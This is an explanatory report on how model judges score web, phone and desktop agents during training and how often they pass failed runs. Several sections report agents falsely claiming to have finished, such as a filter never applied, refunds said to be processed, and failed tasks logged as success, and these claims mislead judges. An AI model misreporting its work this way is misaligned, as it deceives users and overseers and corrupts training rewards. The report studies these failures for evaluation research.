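# False success signals from model judges in the training of web and computer-use agents

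## How agents are trained on live websites with a model as judge

A web agent is an AI model that operates a browser for a person. It receives a request in ordinary language, looks at the page, clicks, types and scrolls, and reports back when it has finished. Similar models that operate phone apps and desktop programs are also called agents. Developers start from a vision-language model (a language model that also takes in images) and improve it largely through practice. The agent attempts thousands of tasks, each attempt gets a score, and training shifts the model towards the behavior that scored well.

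Scoring is the hard part of training an agent on a live shop or booking site, because the developer usually has no program that can check whether the agent did what the user wanted. The developer instead gives a recording of the attempt to another model, the judge, which decides whether the attempt succeeded. The judge's mistakes carry directly into training, and the most serious is the false success, in which the judge marks a failed attempt as successful.

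### One shopping task, from request to update

In *OpenWebRL*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small agent on live websites. In one example from the paper, the user wants a sofa added to the cart. It must be black leather, seat three or more people, have a rating of four stars or higher, and be the cheapest one that qualifies.

The agent, built on an open model with four billion parameters, opens the site in a real browser. At each step it gets a screenshot, the page's address, the list of open tabs and a short message about the result of its last action, such as that a click opened a new page or a scroll moved nothing. (Other agents read the accessibility tree, a text description of the page's elements made for screen readers.) The agent writes its reasoning and then one or more commands from a list of thirteen. In the shopping runs that Yang and colleagues show, it gives up on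 filters and sort menus that have no effect, opens product pages directly, and returns to the results when a product is unsuitable. It ends with the command "done", which includes its answer to the user.

A run, also called a trajectory or rollout, is a record of one such attempt as a sequence of screens, actions and written reasoning. The agent's action at each screen depends on its policy, the learned tendency to choose certain actions in certain situations. Training changes the policy, which is stored in the model's weights.

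A run that hits the step limit or ends without a final answer automatically scores zero and does not go to the judge. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, judges the remaining runs. It receives the request, the final answer, the list of actions with the browser's messages, and three screenshots from late in the run. The judge's instructions are to trust the screenshots over everything else, fail any run that leaves part of the request undone, and explain its reasoning before writing SUCCESS or NOT SUCCESS. In the sofa task, the screenshots might well show the product page and the cart, but they would be unlikely to show that no cheaper sofa met the conditions. The judge has to rely on the list of actions to check that.

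The paper prints one verdict in full, for a different request, which was to find the five-star dentist closest to postcode 98011. The agent searched a directory of doctors, set the filter to five stars and answered with a name, an address, a rating and a distance of 0.2 miles. But the directory's location was set to Quincy, Washington, and the agent never changed it. The judge failed the run because the screenshots showed the wrong location. The error would have been much easier to miss from the answer alone.

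A few lines of code then convert the verdict into a reward of 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail. A run that ends because the agent kept writing commands the browser could not execute gets −1. This is an outcome reward, a single reward given at the end for whether the agent reached the goal. It gives no credit for finding the right department or using filters sensibly. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents*, a survey by Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026), describes this arrangement as standard and notes the drawback that the agent has to learn about dozens of steps from one number.

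*Proposer-Agent-Evaluator (PAE)* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) got better results from judging only the outcome than from judging every step. When Claude 3 Sonnet judged each step, it rated the steps too generously, and the agent trained on those ratings ended up worse than it had started.

In the last stage of the loop, an algorithm adjusts the agent's weights to make the actions in highly rewarded runs more likely, and the updated agent returns to the websites. Yang and colleagues did this 90 times in their main training, over about 54,000 runs. They estimated that the 43,200 calls to the judge in a typical training cost about $545, or a little over a cent each. Average success on three sets of live-web tasks rose from 52.0% before the main training to 68.4% after it and a further round with longer runs, though models also judged those tests.

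### Why live sites offer no programmed check

The alternative to a judge is a programmed check, which decides success by inspecting the final state, such as a database entry or a saved file. WebArena, a widely used test built from copies of websites on the researchers' own machines, uses such checks. *Autonomous Evaluation and Refinement of Digital Agents* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes how each of WebArena's 812 tasks comes with a handwritten test that, for example, compares an element of the page with a reference value. On a copy of a furniture shop's website, a few lines of code could look up the contents of the cart.

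On a live shopping site, trainers can't check the database because it belongs to the shop. *Fara-1.5* (Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives closed back ends as a reason why full programmed checking may not be feasible on live sites. The trainer's code can still read the page's address or text, and Hu and colleagues list such traces as one advantage of training on graphical interfaces. A confirmed database entry is better evidence than either, but only the site's operator can look it up.

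Purchases raise another difficulty because researchers cannot reset a real shop after each of 54,000 attempts. When Awadallah and colleagues collect runs on live sites, they forbid the agent to create accounts, complete a checkout or send messages, and they discard any run that moves toward one of these actions. Many tasks therefore stop at the cart or the search result, before the action that would leave a definite record.

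For some tasks, no one can write down the right answer in advance. *WebVoyager* (He, Yao and colleagues, 2024) has 643 tasks on 15 popular sites, and only 22.3% of them had an answer stable enough to list. The others asked for summaries, had many acceptable answers, or depended on information that changes, such as flight prices.

Even where code can check whether a task succeeded, someone has to write a check for each task. That is manageable for WebArena's 812 tasks, but *WebGym* (Bai, Taymanov and colleagues, 2026) trains on about 292,000 tasks across more than 127,000 websites. Zhou and colleagues tried having Claude 3 Sonnet write the checks, with three of WebArena's as examples. The results often contained made-up conditions for success, such as a page address that did not exist, and most of the tasks became impossible to learn.

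A model judge is attractive despite its errors because checking a task is thought to be easier than doing it. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a model that is poor at finding a product and adding it to the cart but may still be able to tell from a final screenshot whether the product is there. Their results support the idea fairly well. Qwen2VL-7B completed only 7.5% of a set of tasks on copied sites when it acted as the agent. When it invented the practice tasks and judged the runs for another agent, that agent's success on the same set rose from 18.0% to 23.1%, according to programmed checks. The argument is weaker for a task such as buying the cheapest sofa, because a final screenshot can show that a sofa is in the cart but not how its price compares with all the others the agent passed over.

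### Two uses of a verdict

In filtered fine-tuning, an agent makes many runs and is then trained to imitate only those that a judge passes. Zhou and colleagues did this repeatedly on live sites, using each improved agent to produce the next batch of runs. Other developers train their agent on a different model's runs, filtered in the same way. *Weblica* (2026) describes training on 51,700 runs of a larger Qwen agent that a GPT-4o judge had passed. Awadallah and colleagues have an agent built on GPT-5.4 attempt the tasks, and they keep a run only if it passes separate checks for correctness, efficiency, and whether the agent asked the user before an irreversible step. On live sites, a model checks correctness by writing a marking scheme for the task and scoring the run, which must receive at least 0.8 to pass.

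Filtering also lets developers collect runs and train on them at different times. *InSTA* (2025) argues for this separation because weak agents that practise on the live web fill it with junk text and take bandwidth from real users. It used Llama 3.1 70B as the judge and had 7,463 runs left after filtering.

Group-relative reinforcement learning also uses the failed runs. The agent attempts the same task several times, and training compares each run's reward with the group's average. The usual algorithm is GRPO (group relative policy optimization). Yang and colleagues use groups of five. If the judge passes two of five sofa runs, those two score above the average, so the update makes every action in them more likely and every action in the other three less likely. All steps in a run share the same credit, so a pointless detour in a passed run is reinforced as much as the click that found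 the sofa. If all five runs get the same reward, there is nothing to compare, and training drops the group. This removes tasks the agent always solves and tasks it never solves, including many that a site was blocking.

Yang and colleagues compared the two methods from the same starting point. The agent's success on test tasks fell below 30% under filtered fine-tuning and rose above 50% under the group-relative method. The comparison isn't quite clean, since the imitating agent also trained without the rule that drops uniform groups. Imitation can also work at scale. In WebGym, Bai and colleagues used a method that Yang and colleagues class as filtered imitation, and it raised an agent's success on unfamiliar websites from 26.2% to 42.9%. A false success does harm under either method because the agent learns to repeat it, and the group-relative method also lowers the relative scores of the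 other runs in the group.

### How verdicts became a training reward

Model judges were first used to test web agents. In January 2024, He and colleagues used GPT-4V, OpenAI's model for images at the time, to score their agent on live sites without paying people to watch every run. They gave it the task, the agent's answer and the screenshots. On 300 tasks, GPT-4V agreed with human evaluators 85.3% of the time when it saw all the screenshots and 75.3% when it saw only the last one.

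In April 2024, Pan and colleagues moved from using a model judge for testing to using one for training. They had a model judge a phone agent's runs, trained the agent on the runs it approved, and reported a relative improvement of around 75%. In June, Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024) used the judge's verdict as the reward for reinforcement learning in *DigiRL*. Their agents operated Android phones, partly on shopping tasks such as searching an electronics shop for a headset and selecting the first result, and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored each run 1 for success or 0 for failure. The trained agent succeeded on 67.2% of tasks, compared with 17.7% for an agent trained to imitate human demonstrations. They used a model as judge because it needed neither access to the phone's internal state nor a handwritten rule for each task, and most such systems still use one for the same reason.

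Two more systems followed before the end of 2024. WebRL used self-hosted websites and a judge trained for the purpose. It turned failed tasks into easier or harder variants for the next round, as *AutoGLM* (2024) describes. Zhou and colleagues used live sites such as Amazon and also had a model invent the practice tasks, so people supplied little more than the names of the websites. Their judge saw the last three screenshots and the final answer, and differed from human evaluators on 8.6% of runs.

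The design has changed little since then. *Scaling Web Agent Training through Automatic Data Generation and Fine-grained Evaluation* (2026) still tests agents with He and colleagues' procedure, but replaces the retired GPT-4V with GPT-4o. The prompt in OpenWebRL keeps much of the 2024 wording and adds the list of actions. He and colleagues told the judge to believe statements in the agent's answer that the screenshots did not mention, but Yang and colleagues let such statements count only if they fit the screenshots and the actions. Some judges receive far less information. The one in *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) is given the request, the actions and the final page, and replies YES or NO.

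### What a judge's error rates mean over 100 runs

Four measures describe how often a judge errs. The false positive rate is the share of failed runs that the judge passes, and the false negative rate is the share of successful runs that it rejects. Recall is the share of successful runs that it passes, so a recall of 85% means a false negative rate of 15%. Precision is the share of passed runs that were successful.

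Suppose an agent makes 100 runs and succeeds in 20 of them. A judge with 85% recall passes 17 of the 20 successes. If its false positive rate is 30%, it also passes 24 of the 80 failures. The judge therefore reports 41 successes, about twice the true number, and its precision is 41% (17 of 41). In filtered fine-tuning, more than half of the examples the agent learns to imitate would be failures.

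| Real successes in 100 runs | False positive rate | Successful runs passed | Failed runs passed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30% | 17 | 24 | 41% |
| 20 | 5% | 17 | 4 | 81% |
| 60 | 30% | 51 | 12 | 81% |

*Recall is 85% in every row.*

Cutting the false positive rate to 5% raises precision to 81%. Precision also reaches 81% if the judge stays the same but grades a better agent, one that succeeds 60% of the time. The same judge has lower precision on a weaker agent because there are more failures it could wrongly pass and fewer real successes. Its passes are therefore least reliable early in training or on hard tasks, where real successes are rare.

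Developers most often report how often a judge agrees with people, but this figure can hide how many failed runs the judge passes. *Weblica* reports 88% agreement for its GPT-4o judge. If an agent succeeds in 20 of 100 runs, a judge could reach 88% by rejecting 12 successful runs and passing no failed ones, for a precision of 100%. It could also reach 88% by passing all 20 successful runs and 12 failed ones, for a precision of 62.5%. A judge that rejected every run would still agree with people 80% of the time.

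## How often judges pass runs that failed

To measure how often a judge passes failed runs, researchers need human-labeled runs that include many failures. Several such collections have appeared since 2025. In them, judges pass from about 2% to well over half of the failed runs, depending on the judge, the material it reads and how hard the runs are to grade.

### The same web runs, judged in 2025 and 2026

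*AGENTREWARDBENCH* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) is the first test of judges for web agents. Agents based on GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5-VL attempted 351 tasks from five existing benchmarks. Most of the tasks took place on copies of shopping sites and forums or on ServiceNow, a platform for office and IT work, and a few took place on live websites. Six researchers who specialize in web agents reviewed the resulting 1,302 runs and recorded whether the agent reached the goal, whether it caused side effects and whether it kept repeating the same actions.

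Twelve judges then graded the runs. They differed in model and input. Some got the final screenshot, some the final page's accessibility tree, and one a summary of the changes from page to page. GPT-4o with the accessibility tree had the highest precision, at 69.8%, with 83.1% recall. The judge with the lowest precision scored 52.5%, so nearly half of the runs it passed had failed.

The paper mistakenly explains the 70% ceiling as meaning that judges wrongly mark 30% of runs as successful. About 30% of the runs that the best judge passed had failed, which is far fewer than 30% of all runs. In a later sample of the same data, 32% of the runs were successes. At that rate, out of every 100 runs, the GPT-4o judge would pass 27 of the 32 successes and about 12 of the 68 failures. The wrong passes would be 12% of all runs and 17% of the failed ones. The 30% figure is still the main concern for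 filtered fine-tuning, because it trains on the runs that the judge passed.

Precision also varied a lot between kinds of task. The same GPT-4o judge reached 94.6% on a set of basic ServiceNow tasks and 63.0% on a harder set, where the agents succeeded in only 9% to 18% of runs. Some of that drop is due to the rarity of successes. The errors also varied between agents. On WebArena, the judge put the Qwen2.5-VL agent's success rate at 52.6%, while the experts put it at 33.3%. The judge therefore ranked it above the GPT-4o agent, which the experts had rated nine points higher than the Qwen2.5-VL agent.

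All of these judges ran on models from 2024 and early 2025. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, November 2026) tested newer models as judges on 292 of the runs. Each judge received the request, the page addresses, the agent's actions and shortened reasoning, and the final page's accessibility tree, but no screenshots. It returned a probability of success, with 50% as the pass mark.

| Judge | Successful runs passed (of 92) | Failed runs passed (of 200) | Precision | Recall |
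|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 32 | 4 | 89% | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, with reasoning | 50 | 6 | 89% | 54% |
| GPT-5.6, with reasoning | 60 | 14 | 81% | 65% |
| GPT-5.6, without reasoning | 58 | 17 | 77% | 63% |
| Kev-4B | 81 | 43 | 65% | 88% |

*The counts follow from the published percentages. Kev-4B is a small model that returns a probability without writing any text.*

The four judges that generate text passed between 2% and 9% of the failures, compared with about 17% for GPT-4o. But they also rejected many successful runs, including 42 of the 92 successes in the case of Opus 5.5.

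Part of this comes from a stricter threshold for passing a run. When Subramanian raised Kev-4B's threshold until its precision reached about 82%, its recall fell from 88% to 29%. GPT-5.6 with reasoning kept a recall of 65% at almost the same precision, so the stronger judges are also better at distinguishing successful runs from failed ones. The missing screenshots may also have lowered recall somewhat. Almost a third of the runs came from VisualWebArena, where tasks depend on pictures, and a judge that cannot see the pictures has a reason to reject a run.

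Low recall is tolerable in filtered fine-tuning because a developer can collect more runs to replace the successful ones the judge rejected. It is more harmful in group-relative training, where rejecting a successful run can penalize the actions that made it succeed.

### False positive rates on four platforms

*OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, July 2026) is the largest comparison of judges so far. It used new runs instead of old ones, which often had faulty labels or ambiguous requests. Agents from the Claude, Gemini, Kimi and Qwen families worked on websites, Android phones, and Ubuntu and Windows computers for up to 100 steps. The final set has 440 successes and 579 failures. For each run, the 27 judges saw all the actions and reasoning and the last five screenshots.

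The researchers also picked out 284 hard runs, mostly ones the human annotators had at first disagreed on. About 70% of these failed, and many read like completed tasks.

| Judge | All runs: failures passed | All runs: successes rejected | Hard runs: failures passed | Hard runs: successes rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11.1% | 8.9% | 30.3% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.2% | 8.2% | 32.3% | 33.7% |
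| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19.7% | 2.5% | 54.5% | 9.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 19.8% | 6.2% | 53.5% | 20.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 7.8% | 27.0% | 22.7% | 69.8% |
| GPT-4o | 31.0% | 3.2% | 82.8% | 9.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 53.7% | 0.2% | 98.5% | 1.2% |

*False positive and false negative rates, calculated from the recall figures of Sun and colleagues.*

Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest accuracy on the full set, at 89.7%, but it still passed one in nine failed runs. The median judge passed about 21% of the failures. Even the lowest of these rates is a problem when an agent rarely succeeds. If an agent succeeds in 20 of 100 runs, Opus 4.8 would pass about 18 of the successes and 9 of the failures, so a third of the runs it passed would be false successes.

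On the hard runs, the judges' average accuracy fell to 52% and the best fell to 69.7%, the same score a judge would get by rejecting every run without reading it. With the obvious failures gone, some judges caught few of those that remained, and Qwen3-VL-30B caught only 3 of 198. These runs were chosen for their difficulty, so the rates do not predict how often a judge would err in ordinary training.

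Across all the judges, wrong passes outnumbered wrong rejections by three to one, and by about two to one for the strongest. Sun and colleagues had a model sort the errors, with human checks, and two-thirds were incomplete tasks that a judge had accepted. They also report that this was the most common error for every judge, making up at least 48% of its mistakes, but their own figures rule that out for GPT-5.2, which wrongly passed about 45 runs and wrongly rejected about 119.

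The more reliable judges were also expensive. At list prices, grading the full set once cost about $45 with GPT-5.5 and $100 with Opus 4.8, or nearly ten cents a run for Opus. At the Opus price, the 43,200 verdicts in the training that Yang and colleagues described would have cost about $4,200 instead of $545. To close this gap, Sun and colleagues trained open judges on nearly 100,000 verdicts on which several strong judges had agreed. The larger one, with 35 billion parameters, passed 13.8% of the failed runs and rejected 15.0% of the successful ones. Those error rates are close to the commercial judges' rates, and the open judge cost at most a thirtieth of what the best of them cost.

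### Agreement bias, and why more votes do not remove it

A better prompt might be enough to correct a lenient judge. In *LET'S THINK IN TWO STEPS*, Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025) tested many remedies for what they call agreement bias, the tendency of judges to approve flawed runs and write plausible reasons for doing so. They used about 1,300 runs from VisualWebArena and from OSWorld, a test on desktop computers. The agents had succeeded in 47% of the VisualWebArena runs and 22% of the OSWorld runs.

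The researchers tried judge models from more than 13 families and used at least 28 prompt templates. Some templates changed the order of the criteria or the names of the grades, which are standard ways to reduce bias in model judges. Other versions had the judge reason before deciding, marked the clickable elements on the screenshots, supplied criteria written for the test, or took a majority of several verdicts.

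All 14 of the models and settings in the main comparison leaned towards approval. Gemini 2.5 Lite caught only 34% of the failed runs and GPT-4.1 mini 40%, both below the 50% that the paper's headline claim gives as the low end. The best, GPT-5 with extended reasoning, caught 78%. GPT-4.1, which Yang and colleagues later used with a different prompt to train their agent, caught 64%.

Most of the remedies did little. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, failure detection on VisualWebArena was 44% without written reasoning and 47% with it. Criteria written for the test raised it to 53%, and extended reasoning raised it to 55%. The judges normally chose between success, partial success and failure, with partial success counted as a failure. Limiting them to success and failure, a common choice, lowered detection from 47% to 36%, presumably because they passed some half-finished runs that they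 would otherwise have graded as partial successes.

In tests by Andrade and colleagues, majority voting barely changed how often judges caught failed runs. Detection went from 47% to 48% on VisualWebArena and from 63% to 62% on OSWorld. Voting helps when each vote is more likely to be right than wrong, because the correct votes then usually outnumber the errors. But across thousands of verdicts, a single verdict on a failed VisualWebArena run had only a 48% chance of being correct. If five such votes were independent, their majority would be right about 46% of the time.

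Combining different judges helps little because they tend to make mistakes on the same runs. In OSReward, a vote among the top three judges beat the best single judge by about one point. At least one judge in the pool was right on 99% of the runs, but voting does not reveal which one. When Sun and colleagues ran the same judge twice on the same material, with some randomness in its output, 6% to 9% of the verdicts changed. These changes hardly affect an average over a thousand runs, but in training each one gives some run the wrong reward.

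The judges in the agreement-bias study saw screenshots and actions but none of the agent's own writing, so the false claims of success that mislead judges in other studies cannot explain the leniency here. Andrade and colleagues suspect several causes, including the way models learn to please human raters, but their experiments do not test this. Weaker judges were more lenient, and judges were more lenient on the runs of stronger agents. The added leniency toward stronger agents partly offsets the gain in precision that comes with a better agent.

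The researchers calculated these rates using programmed checks in place of human labels. This could exaggerate the bias, because when a check wrongly rejects a successful run, a judge that correctly accepts it looks lenient. Such rejections are common. In Lù and colleagues' data, the official checks missed 44% of the successes. Andrade and colleagues therefore repaired the clear faults in VisualWebArena's checks, and the repaired checks agreed almost perfectly with human labels on a separate set of runs. Faulty checks are therefore unlikely to explain the low detection rates on VisualWebArena.

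### Judges that are too strict

Some judges mainly make the opposite error, rejecting runs that succeeded. GPT-5.2 had the lowest false positive rate in OSReward but rejected more than a quarter of the successful runs. Claude Haiku 4.5 also wrongly rejected slightly more runs than it wrongly passed.

In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (August 2026), Wang, Gu and colleagues collected 931 human-labeled runs of phone agents in 68 Android apps, 53% of them successful. They tested six ways of presenting a run to a judge, each with five models. Accuracy ranged from 76.4% to 90.9%. Gemini 3 Flash reached the highest accuracy with the simplest method, which showed it the actions and up to 48 screenshots from across the run.

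Wang and colleagues also examined the runs that a model misjudged under at least four of five methods. GPT-5-mini had 48 such runs, and 30 of them were successes that it rejected. In 12 cases it relied too much on the last screenshot and missed that the agent had finished the task earlier. In others it did not recognize an unusual but valid result, or the agent's change was not visible on the screen. Qwen2.5-VL-72B had 78 such runs, and 71 of them were failed runs that it passed. It overlooked conditions such as "nearest" in 27 cases, accepted partial results in another 27, and passed a screen that merely resembled the right one in 17. Only 22 runs appeared in both lists.

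But GPT-5-mini was more lenient in OSReward, where it passed 19.8% of the failed runs and rejected only 6.2% of the successful ones. The two studies gave it different instructions and different runs, and Wang and colleagues counted only the most persistent errors. A developer therefore cannot tell from the model alone whether a judge will be too strict or too lenient, and needs to measure this with the prompt and the kind of run that the training will use.

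How a judge reads a run can also affect how lenient it is. In *iOSWorld*, Jang, Woodside and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.4 Mini to grade agents on a simulated iPhone. On 128 runs of a Claude Opus 4.6 agent, the judge's verdicts matched human verdicts 89% of the time. The researchers also tried a version that graded each screenshot separately, but it was more lenient and no better at separating successes from failures, so they kept the version that read the whole run.

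### How far to trust the human labels

People do not always agree on whether a run succeeded. Lù and colleagues had a second person label the GPT-4o agent's WebArena runs, and the two labels matched on 89.3% of them. They did not publish a figure for the other agents or tests. In the phone study, where two to four people labeled every run, pairs of annotators agreed 88.4% of the time. Agreement was lower in OSReward, at 83.3%, and its three annotators were unanimous on 75% of the runs.

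If two annotators make mistakes independently and equally often, 89% agreement implies that each is right about 94% of the time. The same calculation for OSReward gives about 91% per annotator, barely above the best judge's 89.7%. The final labels should be more accurate, because all three teams reviewed disagreements. In OSReward, two senior reviewers examined each of the 282 disputed runs together, and the team dropped 109 runs with quality problems. A further check of 373 candidates for the hard subset still found 18 wrong labels.

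Labeling errors on this scale cannot explain why a judge passes a third or half of all failures, but they matter much more for the best recent results. Subramanian used only the first annotation of each run and left out those marked "unsure". Opus 5.5 passed 6 of the 200 runs labeled as failures, so a few wrong labels could considerably raise or lower its false positive rate. The ranking of the top judges in that test is therefore uncertain.

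Annotators may also apply different standards. In OSReward, a correct answer still counts as a failure if the agent guessed or remembered it instead of finding it in the app or on the site. Sun and colleagues gave the judges the same rule, but a judge with a looser rule would produce more false successes on the same runs.

Finally, the annotators, like the judges, worked mainly from recordings, though those in Lù and colleagues' study could open the website when the screenshots were not enough. Annotators who rely on the recording alone can miss the same errors as a judge. When both miss an error, the judge's false success is counted as a real one.

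## Judges that accept the agent's claim to have finished

The recording of a run usually includes the agent's own account of what it did. If the agent falsely writes that it has finished, the judge may repeat the statement and pass the run. Sun and colleagues report that when judges in OSReward accepted an incomplete task, they typically did so because the agent claimed to have completed it.

### How the claim reaches the judge

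Many agents write some reasoning before each action, and some judges read all of it. The prompt Lù and colleagues wrote for their own judges includes the page address, action and agent's reasoning for every step, but only the final page, as a screenshot or an accessibility tree. Runs on live websites often end with an answer to the user, which He and colleagues' judge reads together with the screenshots. Agents that serve customers by chat finish by telling the customer, for example, that a refund has gone through.

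In a long run, this text is often the judge's only evidence for most of the steps. The OSReward judges saw only the last five screenshots, so in a 60-step run they had only text for about the first 55 steps. Judges also do worse on longer runs. Sun and colleagues compared eight judges' verdicts on OSWorld runs with OSWorld's programmed checks and found that the judges' false positive rate rose from 20% to 37% once runs went past 16 steps.

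A written claim is also easier for the judge to use than a screenshot. To tell from a screenshot whether a search filter is active, the judge has to find the right part of the page and interpret it. If the agent writes that it applied the filter, the judge can match that statement directly to the request, which uses the same words. Lù and colleagues add that language models tend to agree with what they read even when it is wrong, a tendency researchers had already seen outside web tasks. These explanations are plausible, but neither team tested them separately.

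### A search filter that the agent never applied

One of the clearest cases in Lù and colleagues' data is a multi-step ServiceNow task in which the user asked the agent to apply a search filter that included a unique ID. The agent tried several times and failed, then wrote in its reasoning that it had succeeded, although no filter was active. A GPT-4o judge passed the run, writing in its own reasoning that the agent had applied the filter.

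The judge had some evidence against the claim, because the action history included the failed attempts, though an action history often doesn't show whether an action worked. The final page could have shown whether the filter was applied, but only if the list to be filtered was still open at the end of the task. Otherwise, the agent's sentence may have been the only direct statement about the filter. The prompt described the agent's reasoning simply as its thought process and did not tell the judge to distrust claims made there.

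An agent's misreading of a page can mislead a judge in the same way. In another run, the user asked for the product in the second row and second column. The agent opened the second product in the first row and wrote that it was in the second row and second column. The judge had no screenshot and little else to check this claim against, and it concluded that the agent had reached the right product page.

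Lù and colleagues also tested a GPT-4o mini judge that was given only the page addresses and the agent's actions and reasoning, without any page content. Adding the final screenshot raised its precision from 60.7% to 64.5% and its recall from 73.9% to 78.3%. Either the screenshot added little to the text, or the judge made little use of it.

### What changes a verdict

In OSReward, Sun and colleagues removed or changed one part of the input at a time and ran twelve of their judges again.

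| Change | Effect on accuracy | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the agent's reasoning and actions | −7.2 points | 22.7% |
| Remove only the reasoning | −1.8 points | 11.6% |
| Show the last three screenshots, or the first and the last two, instead of the last five | less than 0.5 points | 5–7% |
| Change nothing, but run the judge again with some randomness | almost none | 6–9% |

Removing all the text had by far the largest effect, and the loss was several times larger on websites. Sun and colleagues attribute this to missing typed words, such as search queries, which the last few screenshots may no longer show. A simpler reason may also contribute: in their setup, a web agent gives its final answer through an action, so a judge that cannot see the actions probably cannot see the answer either. It would then have to fail the run, because it is instructed to fail any run that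 lacks a requested answer.

Sun and colleagues conclude that judges' verdicts depend far more on the agent's account than on the screenshots, and that a confident closing claim can therefore fool a judge. Their results support only part of this. The judges became less accurate without the text, so on balance it helped them. Removing the actions, which record what the agent clicked and typed, caused most of the loss in accuracy, and removing the agent's reasoning caused much less.

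When the reasoning was hidden, 11.6% of verdicts changed and accuracy fell by 1.8 points. About 6.7% of verdicts must therefore have gone from right to wrong, and about 4.9% from wrong to right.

The screenshot tests are harder to interpret. Replacing five late screenshots with three mostly removes ones that resemble those that remain. Varying the number of screenshots from one to sixteen made no consistent difference either, so the judges seem to have gained little from earlier screens when they already had the text. But every test kept at least one screenshot, so the tests cannot show how much screenshots contribute in total.

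These tests also removed the agent's text rather than changing it. In January 2026, other researchers reported that changing only the agent's written reasoning substantially raised judges' false positive rates.

Judges can accept an agent's false claim of success even when the prompt warns them about such claims. The prompt for all the OSReward judges included a warning that the action history might wrongly claim success and that the listed actions might not have worked. In one failed run, the task required the agent to run "git status" in a terminal. The command appears nowhere in the run and the terminal shows no output from it, yet several judges accepted the agent's account. Sun and colleagues did not run the same judges without the warning, so it may still have prevented some errors.

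### Judges still fail when the claim is hidden

If judges were simply accepting the agent's claim to have finished, they should do much better when it is hidden. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) tested this on tau2-bench, where agents handle customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecom company. The agents chat with a simulated customer and change records through software tools, so there are no screenshots. Code then compares the final records with the correct ones.

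The data contain 9,876 runs by eight families of models, and 1,730 failed. In 36% of the failures, the agent's closing message claimed success. The share was almost half for the airline and the shop but only 3% for the telecom company, where the simulated customer could check the result. Advani calls these runs "false successes" whether or not a judge passes them. This report uses the term "false claims" to distinguish them from the judge's errors. Advani found them by searching the closing messages for phrases such as "has been processed". A manual check of 200 runs agreed with the labels from this search 91.5% of the time.

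Five judges, all models from 2024 and 2025, then read about 300 runs, split roughly equally among false claims of success, real successes and honest failures, in which the agent reported that it could not finish. Each judge gave a verdict on whether the agent had completed the task and a confidence level for that verdict, and Advani combined the two into a failure score.

The results are given as AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that the judge gives a randomly chosen false claim a higher failure score than a randomly chosen real success. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC does not depend on a pass mark, so simply making a judge stricter does not raise it.

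| Judge | Full transcript | Checklist | Turn by turn | No closing message | No agent text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| o3-mini | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

*AUROC for telling false claims from real successes. The checklist told the judge to verify, among other things, that the tools had worked. "No agent text" left the customer's requests and the tool calls and results.*

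No judge reached 0.65 under any of the five prompts. A more skeptical wording, which warned that agents sometimes falsely claim completion, also failed to raise any judge above that level. Three judges also received the official task description, including the list of expected actions, and the best of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, reached 0.63. Advani compares this with its 0.64 without the closing message and concludes that missing information was not the problem. Its 0.58 on the full transcript is a fairer comparison, so the description may have helped a little.

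Hiding the closing message raised the average AUROC of the five judges from 0.53 to 0.56, and removing everything the agent had written raised it to 0.54. With about a hundred runs of each kind, chance could easily move a single judge's figure by 0.04, so most of these differences may be noise. The judges could barely separate false claims from real successes even when they could not see the claim.

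An agent's claim of success has some effect on judges' verdicts. Advani took runs in which the agent had failed and said so, and had a model rewrite the closing messages to claim success, leaving the actions unchanged. As judges, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each changed their verdicts on 11 of 45 such runs (24%).

The judges also consistently gave honest failures higher failure scores than false claims of success. They did so under every prompt, including the two that hid the closing message or all of the agent's text, so they must have been using other differences as well as the agent's claim, perhaps the actions an agent takes when it gives up.

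Advani repeated the test on AppWorld, where agents don't write a closing message. They write code that operates simulated apps for email, payments, music and shopping, and end by recording "success" or "fail" in a database. The judges saw only the list of calls the agent had made to the apps and, in some versions, the task. They read 100 failed runs that the agent had recorded as successes and 100 that it had recorded as failures. GPT-4o had the best AUROC, 0.54, when given a hint about which calls can change anything. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.37 from the calls alone and 0.29 when it also saw the task. Advani attributes the results to the judges taking a long, complex series of calls as a sign of completion.

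The AUROC scores well below 0.5 show that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to rate a run as more complete when the agent had recorded it as complete, although the judge could not see the agent's record. The test does not measure how often judges pass failed runs, because all 200 runs had failed. A judge that correctly gave every run the same high failure score would get an AUROC of 0.5.

Run length explains this only in part, if at all. On the easiest tasks, runs recorded as successes averaged 23 calls and those recorded as failures averaged 37. On the hardest tasks, the averages were 51 and 34. A judge that preferred longer runs would have favored the admitted failures on the easy tasks and the false claims of success on the hard ones.

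Belief in the agent's claim only partly explains why judges approve failed runs. These runs often contain other signs of completion, such as a saved file or a plausible series of steps. An agent that claims to have finished has often taken most of the steps of a successful run, so the run can look complete even without the claim. In one OSReward run, the agent repeatedly failed to insert an image into a technical drawing but then saved the file, and judges mistook the faulty drawing for a finished one. The judges that Andrade and colleagues tested saw none of the agent's writing and still leaned towards approval.

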